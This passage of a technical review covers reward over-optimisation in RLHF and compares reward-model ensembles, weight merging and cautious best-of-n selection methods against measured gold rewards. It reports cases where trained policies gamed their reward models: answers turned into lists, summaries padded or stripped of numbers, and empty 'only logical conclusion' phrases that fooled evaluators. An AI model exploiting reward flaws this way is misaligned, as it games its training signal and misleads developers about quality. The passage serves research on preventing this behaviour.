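In 2023, Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble contained five reward models trained on the same 46,000 comparisons. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. The researchers ran the experiments once with the gold model's labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between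 annotators.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples per prompt. With proxy reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but those that used the mean score did over-optimise with noisy labels.

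Win rates are easier to interpret than these percentages, which depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale. By that measure, using an ensemble mattered much more than the choice of rule. With noisy labels, the ensembles' answers beat those of single models about 58% of the time under all three rules. With the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the mean won 72% of comparisons and the variance penalty won 74%.

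The rule for combining the ensemble's scores mattered more when the researchers trained the policy with PPO for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented over-optimisation without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, and the resulting policy was substantially worse. With the small penalty, the ensemble runs remained stable even over 10,000 steps.

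Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores increased about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards responses that some models rated much higher than others. Four reward models worked noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little.

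A developer could not have avoided over-optimisation by using validation loss to choose among the five reward models. Under best-of-n, the model with the highest loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did.

The design favours ensembles because it flips labels at random. If human annotators instead had a consistent preference for long answers, all five models would learn it from the same data, and their scores would agree.

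### Different pretraining and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to look for errors of this kind. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. They combined these into two types of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble all came from the same pretrained model, while those of a pretraining ensemble came from five different ones.

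The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but their scores for extreme samples differed. Given 16 summaries of a Reddit post, two 3-billion-parameter reward models gave the same summary the highest score 57% of the time if they had the same pretraining, but only 40% of the time if their pretraining differed. When one model's scores were used to pick the best summary, the improvement measured by models with different pretraining was only about 76% of the improvement measured by that model. This proportion was the same for the best of 2 summaries as for the best of 64, as expected in the Gaussian case.

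The next table shows how often best-of-n responses beat responses sampled from the policy without selection. Selection used 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean rule, and a larger T5 reward model judged the comparisons.

| Scorer | Summaries, n = 64 | Dialogue, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

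Taking the minimum over the pretraining ensemble gave 88.3% and 79.2%, worse than taking the mean. More cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on summaries.

Different pretraining helped most when reinforcement learning optimised the policy more strongly. On the dialogue task, with the smallest reward models, halving the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the larger model's score for the resulting policy from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.75 to only 1.22 with the pretraining ensemble.

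Even these results may be too favourable, because the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on that data, also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more over-optimisation during reinforcement learning.

Neither type of ensemble removed errors that all its members shared, so the policy still learned changes that every member rewarded. About 8% of the responses in the dialogue data were lists, but after training against the pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of stating something false.

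Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy to responses unlike any in the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their agreement then makes the score look reliable, and the variance penalty offers no protection because there is little variance to penalise.

### What more reward models can achieve

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (May 2026), Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues prove that, as more reward models are averaged, the policy's expected gold reward approaches the value it would have if the policy optimised the average reward model of the training process. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of reward models in the ensemble. The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one training process, that all rewards are bounded, and that the policy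 is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

Adding reward models to the ensemble removes only the part of the error that varies from run to run. If the average reward model equals the gold reward, the policy approaches the best one possible for that KL penalty. But if every training run tends to produce a reward model that favours length, the average does too, and the policy converges on answers that are too long.

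The proof first shows that the mean of k independent scores differs from the process average by an amount that shrinks as 1/√k, then that a small change in the reward can change the optimal policy's gold reward only by a limited amount. The second bound can be very loose because it includes a factor of up to e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute reward. For R = 1, this factor is about 7 at β = 1 and about 5 billion at β = 0.1. So when the KL penalty is weak, the theorem guarantees convergence as k grows but does not show that an ensemble of practical size is close to the limit. It also covers only the mean, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test it on ensembles.

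*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, January 2026) used scorers that were much more varied than copies of one model with different seeds. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the GSM8K school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluating language model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. With the model evaluating its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, because the policy had learned to repeat its final answer and state that it was the only logical conclusion.

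They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy learned to produce similar empty phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. Averaging log-probabilities is fairly cautious, since one evaluator can lower the average sharply by assigning "Yes" a probability near zero. The evaluators were prompted language models, not reward models fitted to preferences, so the result does not carry over exactly to reward-model ensembles. But it shows that scorers from different developers can share a weakness that a policy learns to exploit.

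Showing a single evaluator some of the correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts provided the correct answers for 10% of the training prompts, accuracy remained stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. This method requires some prompts with known answers, which are harder to obtain for open-ended writing than for mathematics.

### Cheaper ways to combine reward models

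A full ensemble of k reward models takes k times as much computation to train and run as a single model. Each model is mostly a Transformer, the neural network that processes the text, plus a small output layer that turns the result into a score. Designs that need less computation share the Transformer among the ensemble's members or merge several trained versions of it.

| Design | Models to store | Passes per response | Separate scores | Can mix pretrainings |
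|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | k | k | yes | yes |
| Shared Transformer, k output layers | about 1 | about 1 | yes | no |
| Shared Transformer, k low-rank adapters | slightly over 1 | k | yes | no |
| Averaged weights | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| Merged experts | 1 | 1 | no | no |

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an ensemble made of one shared Transformer with three output layers. In PPO training with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, it reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. It needed one pass through the preference data, while each separate model trained for three. Sharing nearly all the parameters removes little useful disagreement, because reward models that differ only in fine-tuning have little to begin with.

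Low-rank adapters allow more variety. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that adjusts the shared Transformer, and each member of the ensemble has its own. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared ensembles of three, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Adapters matched separate reward models under best-of-n. Under PPO, the policies scored 4.35 with adapters and 4.20 with separate output layers on a shared Transformer, as measured by MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark. The difference was not much larger than the standard errors of 0.12 and 0.10. Adapters alone did not work well, so the researchers first trained the whole Transformer on part of the preference data. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward performed about as well as using the mean alone.

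Weight averaging combines the models instead of their scores. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models and average their parameters into one, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. According to *WARM*, this works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model remain compatible when their weights are mixed. The method therefore cannot use the differences in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. It also produces only one score, so developers cannot take the minimum of several scores or measure disagreement between them, and would have to estimate uncertainty another way. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained its Gemma 3 models with an improved version of the method, together with rewards from code execution and from known answers to mathematics problems.

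In *UMM-RM*, first posted in December 2025, Fu and Xue (2026) create the variety of an ensemble inside a single reward model. They copy parts of a fine-tuned language model into eight "experts". One expert processes every word, and a router sends each word to some of the other seven. After training the model on preference data, they merge the experts into a model of the original size, using 1,000 preference pairs to set the merging weights of the seven routed experts.

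With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, a single scorer took about one hour to train, an ensemble of four took about four hours, and the merged scorer took about two. The ensemble took four times as long as a single model to score each batch, while the merged scorer was as fast as a single model. During PPO, the versions that used four or six routed experts per word generally reached higher gold rewards than the three ensemble rules and weight averaging. In direct comparisons of the trained policies, the six-expert version beat the mean ensemble 22% to 18% and tied the rest, while the four-expert version lost 12% to 17%. The gold reward still declined after its peak. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the scorers it was used to evaluate.

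The compute and memory needed for a full ensemble are a serious obstacle mainly in online training, where all the reward models have to score new samples at every step. Zhang and colleagues could not run PPO with three separate reward models because of the memory required. Scoring samples to build best-and-worst pairs for DPO is easier, because developers can load one reward model at a time, score all the samples and save the results before training starts. Scoring a finished response takes one pass through a model, while generating it takes a pass for every token, so several reward models of moderate size may use less compute than generating the samples. Saving each model's scores separately also lets developers apply different rules to the chosen and the rejected response.

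## Selecting less extreme samples and discounting uncertain scores

An ensemble checks one reward model's scores against those of others. Developers with a single reward model can rely on it less by not always choosing the top-scored sample, adding a second criterion, or lowering scores that are probably unreliable. They can also test the model's accuracy at the top of its scale and fix the errors they find. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only for choosing which answer to show a user, which leaves the policy unchanged.

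| Remedy | What it changes | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson | How strongly selection favours high scores | Choosing answers |
| MBR-BoN | Adds similarity to the other samples as a criterion | Choosing answers, DPO training |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Limits how much selection can raise any response's probability | Choosing answers |
| Caution | Lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses | Choosing answers |
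| Tail-calibration audit | Limits n where the top scores are unreliable | Choosing answers |
| Rubric refinement | Makes the top of the scale more accurate | GRPO training |

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws and scores n responses as usual but then picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), response i has the probability

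exp( r_i / β ) / Σ exp( r_j / β ),

where the sum runs over the n samples. A β near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large β gives a random choice. Suppose the samples are the four bread responses. With β = 0.5, the rule picks the padded answer D half of the time and the clear answer B 41% of the time, for a mean gold reward of 0.85. Best-of-4 would always pick D, which is worth 0.5.

As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with the same β. For scores between 0 and 1, its divergence from that solution is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n nats. This bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats with 14 samples at β = 0.5, but requires about 55,000 at β = 0.1. Like the KL penalty, the method is also weak against rare flaws.

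Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a variant with a single setting, Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. A response at score quantile u then has its probability multiplied by

(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u − 1)).

This is close to the exponential weighting of quantiles that gives the best win rate for a given divergence. When the two have the same average score quantile, their divergences from the reference policy differ by at most 0.007 nats. Ordinary best-of-n was already near that optimum, so the practical gain is finer control. μ can take any positive value, while n must be a whole number.

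### Tuning selection to the peak of the gold reward

Softer selection helps only if it is soft by the right amount. HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the setting at which the gold reward peaks. It starts from a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores and replaces each proxy score with its quantile u. For best-of-n, it then solves

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

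where r(u) is the gold reward at quantile u. The left side is the rate at which the mean gold reward changes with n. For soft best-of-n, the corresponding condition is that gold reward and score quantile no longer correlate among the selected responses.

The gold scores are the main requirement. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a language-model judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Stronger selection requires more of them. Half of all best-of-64 choices come from roughly the top 1% of scores, and a random set of 1,000 graded responses contains only about ten from that range.

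Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded gold reward, the mean gold reward has at most one turning point as selection strengthens. The theorem also needs r(u) itself to change direction at most once. For example, if the only good responses are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those above the 99.9th, best-of-n returns a good response 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 63% at n = 1,000. A search for a single peak could stop at n = 3 or mistake the low point for the peak.

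In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy agree with the gold reward except at the top, where they reversed the relationship. With the top 5% reversed, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. They then used Coste and colleagues' design to train 44-million-parameter proxies on a gold model's labels. Where over-optimisation occurred, tuning any of the three selection methods avoided the decline in gold reward. Where the proxy was inversely related to the gold reward throughout, the best setting was no selection.

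They did not train any policies on the selected responses. The closest evidence on training comes from Xiao and colleagues' DPO experiments, where using a less extreme chosen response made little difference.

### Favouring responses close to the other samples

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, keep the choice of a single best response but change what counts as best. Their rule, MBR-BoN, picks the response that maximises

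r(x, y) + β · (average similarity between y and the n samples).

The second term comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method used in machine translation that picks the most representative of several candidates. A separate model turns each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the responses are. If nine samples explain that yeast makes bread rise and a tenth gives a fluent but different explanation, the tenth needs a much higher score to be selected.

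Similarity of meaning has an advantage over KL divergence here, because it treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as nearly the same response, while a KL penalty treats them as entirely different outcomes. Jinnai and colleagues also tried a KL term as the second criterion, but in most cases it did not improve on best-of-n.

The similarity term offers little protection against flaws that many samples share. If most of the samples are padded, a padded answer may be the most representative one. The rule also needs some gold scores to set β, whose best value ranged from 0.05 to 20 across datasets and reward models. Setting β on about ten development prompts was enough to beat best-of-n.

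With up to 128 samples per prompt, MBR-BoN chose answers with lower proxy rewards and higher gold rewards than best-of-n in most settings. The proxies' rank correlations with the gold model were only 0.32 to 0.40, so there was a lot of error to avoid.

Jinnai and colleagues then used the rule to build training data. They drew 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored them with the OASST reward model, and made two sets of preference pairs. The chosen response was the MBR-BoN selection in one set and the highest-scored of the 128 in the other. The rejected response was the lowest-scored in both sets. They used 9,690 general instructions, 5,000 prompts on helpfulness and 5,000 on harmlessness, and ran DPO three times per setting.

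Policies trained on the MBR-BoN pairs received higher scores from Eurus, the gold reward model, than policies trained on best-and-worst pairs. Both did better than policies trained on pairs of random samples. This is direct evidence that choosing a less extreme preferred response can improve DPO training when the scorer is weak. It doesn't show why, because the MBR-BoN responses both had higher gold rewards and were closer to what the policy usually writes. Jinnai and colleagues think that both helped. Using the worst of 5 samples as the rejected response, which helped Xiao and colleagues' policies, might add to the benefit, but the experiment didn't test this.

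### Pessimism with a guarantee

MBR-BoN has no guarantee against a large n. Huang, Block and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism to provide one, by applying the chi-squared penalty while choosing an answer instead of during training. The exact solution of the objective with that penalty is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max( 0, (r(x, y) − λ) / β ),

where λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses scoring below λ disappear, and the others gain probability in proportion to how far they exceed it, where the KL solution would increase it exponentially. The algorithm samples from this distribution without training:

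1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max(0, (r − λ)/β) over the samples is 1.
3. Go through a second set of n responses one at a time, accepting each with probability (r − λ)/(R_max − λ), or zero if r is below λ. R_max is the highest possible reward.
4. Return the first accepted response, or one further random sample if none is accepted.

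If the bread responses have their original probabilities (30% each for A, B and C, and 10% for D), β is 0.1 and R_max is 1.8, the threshold is 1.475. The algorithm never accepts A or C, accepts B 69% of the time and always accepts D. It therefore returns B 68% of the time and D 32% of the time, for a mean gold reward of 1.11. The KL solution with the same β returns D 48% of the time and has a mean gold reward of 0.97. Best-of-n with a large n nearly always returns D.

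In best-of-n, n controls both how many responses are considered and how strongly the method selects among them, whereas in this method β alone controls how strongly it selects. Extra samples only bring the output closer to a fixed distribution, in which no response's probability has risen by more than a factor of about R_max/β.

The guarantee uses the same quantities as the earlier bound for best-of-n. ε² is the reward model's average squared error on reference samples, and C measures how far the comparison policy is from the reference policy. Once n exceeds about R_max/β, up to a logarithmic factor, the shortfall from the comparison policy is at most a constant times

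√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

Since n does not appear in the bound, drawing more samples cannot weaken the guarantee. Performance may still decline as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level. With the best β, the bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε, and no method can do better in the worst case. For best-of-n, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), so cutting the reward model's error to an eighth cuts the bound to an eighth with pessimism but only to a quarter with best-of-n. The best β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

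The experiments showed a clear benefit only with the weakest reward model, OASST. When it scored 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% and InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n was slightly ahead on GSM8K, and many of the other differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect that the benefit is harder to see on tasks with only right and wrong answers, since in their theory well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal there.

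### Penalising unfamiliar responses

InferenceTimePessimism treats two responses with the same score alike, even if the reward model is much less reliable on one of them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead estimate the uncertainty of each score. Their method, caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses from the policy. The prediction should be accurate for familiar responses and poor for unusual ones, so the error can serve as a measure of uncertainty:

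cautious score = r(x, y) − λ · ‖predicted activations − actual activations‖².

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the predictor requires prompts and samples but no labels. Yu and colleagues trained it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K problems and used OASST as the reward model. They then tested best-of-n selection on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Each cell gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

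| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and gave a higher peak. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best. The penalty therefore did more than correct unreliable scores, since familiarity predicted correctness better than the reward did.

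Format may explain part of this. The prompt asked for the final answer in a set format. Yu and colleagues describe a long, wrong answer that lacked this format but that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 samples. The penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. A preference for familiar formats would help less in open-ended writing, where no format is required.

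Larger predictors had about half the error of the small ones when predicting the reward model's activations, but they led to slightly lower accuracy because they also learned to predict the activations of unusual responses. The choice of what to predict affected accuracy more. At n = 512, accuracy was 81.0% when the target was the reward model's activations, but never exceeded 74.9% when it was the output of a randomly initialised network, as in a standard method for detecting novelty.

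A single reward model's training data can provide another estimate of uncertainty. Most reward models end in a linear layer, which multiplies the response's features by fitted weights. The data determine a weight well if many training pairs differ in that feature and poorly if few do. Up to a constant factor, the uncertainty of the margin between two responses is

√( δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ),

where δ is the difference between their features and Σ is the sum of δδᵀ over the training pairs. Suppose that only four training pairs differ in length, by a hundred words each, and that length varies independently of other features. D is 200 words longer than B, which gives an uncertainty of 1.0 from length alone, ten times D's lead of 0.1. A penalty of that size would reverse the ranking. With 10,000 such pairs the uncertainty drops to 0.02, and D stays ahead even if its lead comes entirely from annotators' consistent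 preference for length. The formula measures how little data there is, so it misses a bias that the data teach clearly.

Yu and colleagues tested caution only for choosing answers. Khalaf and colleagues list uncertainty estimation among the methods others have proposed for RLHF training.

### The case for ordinary best-of-n

Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n mostly needs a well-chosen n, whereas the remedies above are all based on the assumption that it needs replacing. Block also co-wrote the papers on InferenceTimePessimism and caution.

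Huang and colleagues' theory compares methods by average gold reward, but the size of a reward means little when the only evidence is people's choices between pairs of responses. Sriraman and Block instead compare methods by their win rate against the reference policy, and measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the gold reward about which of two random samples from that policy is better. By these measures, best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than the best method.

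The published experiments fit this view fairly well. Huang and colleagues found only small differences except with the weakest scorer, and Yu and colleagues point out that InferenceTimePessimism rarely beat best-of-n with a well-tuned n. However, win rates count a dangerous answer and a slightly disappointing one as one loss each, so they are least informative about the rare, severe errors that motivate pessimism.

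Best-of-n still over-optimises in this theory when n is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw N samples and return one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. M sets the strength of selection, and raising N no longer increases it. The next table applies this method to the earlier invented case, in which 1 response in 200 has a flaw that raises its score above that of every sound response.

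| Selection | Flawed answers | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 4% | 0.89 |
| Best of 1,000 | 99% | −1.97 |
| Random choice from the top 125 of 1,000 | 4% | 1.05 |

The random choice is safe with 1,000 samples, but it improves only slightly on best-of-8, which takes far less compute. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method when performance does not have to hold up as the number of samples grows. They support the new rule with proofs rather than experiments.

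### Auditing the top of the scale

Choosing a good n requires knowing where the reward model fails. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose an audit based on the curve r(u), the average gold reward at each score quantile. They prove that the performance of best-of-n can have no more turning points than this curve, so performance can decline only if the curve turns down somewhere. The effect of going from n to n + 1 samples depends mainly on the curve near the quantile 1 − 1/n.

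The audit ranks responses of known correctness by score within each prompt. If the top-ranked responses on half of the prompts are less correct on average than all responses to those prompts, the audit caps n at the value that worked best on that half. It then tests whether the cap helps on the other half.

Gui, Shao and colleagues applied this to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt, and compared the top four responses with the average. The top four were worse than average in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With InternLM2-7B, Starling-7B and Nemotron-340B, best-of-n did worse than random choice from the start, and by n = 32 accuracy had fallen by 17, 17 and 8 percentage points respectively. A developer who used one of these models to choose DPO targets for such problems would have trained on worse programs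 than if they had chosen at random.

In the six failing combinations, the caps raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. A rank-based version of soft best-of-n raised it by the same amount and did not require identifying the failures first.

Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the audit did, with an AUC of 0.972 compared with 0.983. AUC here is the chance that a case where the cap helps ranks above one where it doesn't. But the two can disagree. In a synthetic test where errors were largest for poor responses, best-of-n did worse than random selection even though the scorer ranked up to 83% of random pairs correctly.

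The spread of the top scores, which can be measured without gold labels, predicted failures worse than chance (AUC 0.355). This is a reason to doubt methods that rely on scores alone, such as Best-of-Tails (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), which estimates the shape of the score distribution's tail to decide how pessimistic the selection should be. The comparison is indirect, because Gui, Shao and colleagues lacked the data to test Best-of-Tails itself, and the spread of scores is not the same as the shape of their tail.

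An audit cannot find errors that are too rare for its samples to reveal. If 1 response in 200 has the flaw, only about 4% of the top four responses out of 32 would be flawed. Those four would still be much better than average, so the audit would not detect the problem, even though best-of-200 is worse than random choice in that example. Gui, Shao and colleagues therefore warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of samples tested.

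The audit also does not identify the cause of a failure. When the researchers gave one reward model only the answers to mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points. Most of this decline disappeared when they hid the questions but kept the usual conversation format, so the missing questions alone could not explain it.

### Repairing the top of the scale

Capping n avoids the unreliable scores but doesn't correct them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to make them more accurate, following their theorem that errors among high scores do the most damage. They used rubrics, which are checklists written for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and their weights, GPT-4.1-mini judged which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

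Two very good responses may meet every criterion in a rubric and tie. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues scored a pool of candidate responses with the current rubric, took the top two, and asked GPT-4.1 what distinguished them. They used the answer to add a criterion or sharpen an existing one, and could repeat the step with the revised rubric. The candidates came from stronger models because the policy rarely produced excellent answers.

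They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each set of rubrics. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model that reasons before answering. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "excellent" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the diverse set used a wider range of strong models.

| Training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
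| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuning on excellent responses | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Initial rubrics | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one excellent pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four excellent pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four diverse excellent pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The quality of the compared responses mattered, as the theorem predicts. Refining on one excellent pair gained 5.5 percentage points on general prompts, compared with 2.2 for one good pair. Better and more diverse comparisons also reduced over-optimisation during longer training on health and finance.

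Some of the gain may reflect GPT-4.1's own preferences, because it wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Scores also rose on two professional benchmarks with expert-written criteria, from 0.300 to 0.351 in health and from 0.269 to 0.302 in finance. On general prompts, simple fine-tuning on the excellent responses did better than the initial rubrics and came within four points of the best refined ones. The method therefore depends on having better responses than the policy can write, which a frontier developer may not have. Updating the reward model with new human judgements avoids that dependence but costs more.

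### Good responses that caution discards

Rubric refinement is meant to distinguish excellent responses from overrated ones. The cautious selection rules mostly reduce the chance of selecting either. In the table for the rare flaw, a random choice from the top 125 of 1,000 samples returns the flawed response only 4% of the time. If that response, which appears once in 200 samples, were instead a correct proof that deserved its top score, the rule would still return it only 4% of the time, while best-of-1,000 would return it 99% of the time.

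Each method can penalise good responses. MBR-BoN works against a correct answer when most of the samples make the same mistake. Caution marks down an unfamiliar solution even if the reward model scored it accurately. Yu and colleagues call InferenceTimePessimism too conservative because it restrains unusual responses whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

Training can make the loss of an unusual solution permanent. A user who gets an ordinary answer can ask for more samples, but a policy that never trains on the unusual solution is unlikely to learn to produce it more often. As with ensembles, using the cautious score to choose the rejected response too could train the policy to avoid a good but unfamiliar answer.

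Pessimism does the most harm where progress depends on rare successes. TailRL achieved its large speed-ups in the programming task by doing the opposite, giving extra weight to rare high rewards. This was safe because a program measured the speed. With a learned reward model, the right amount of caution depends on how many of the rare, high-scored responses are actually good. Developers can learn this only by having people or a reliable checker grade a sample of them.
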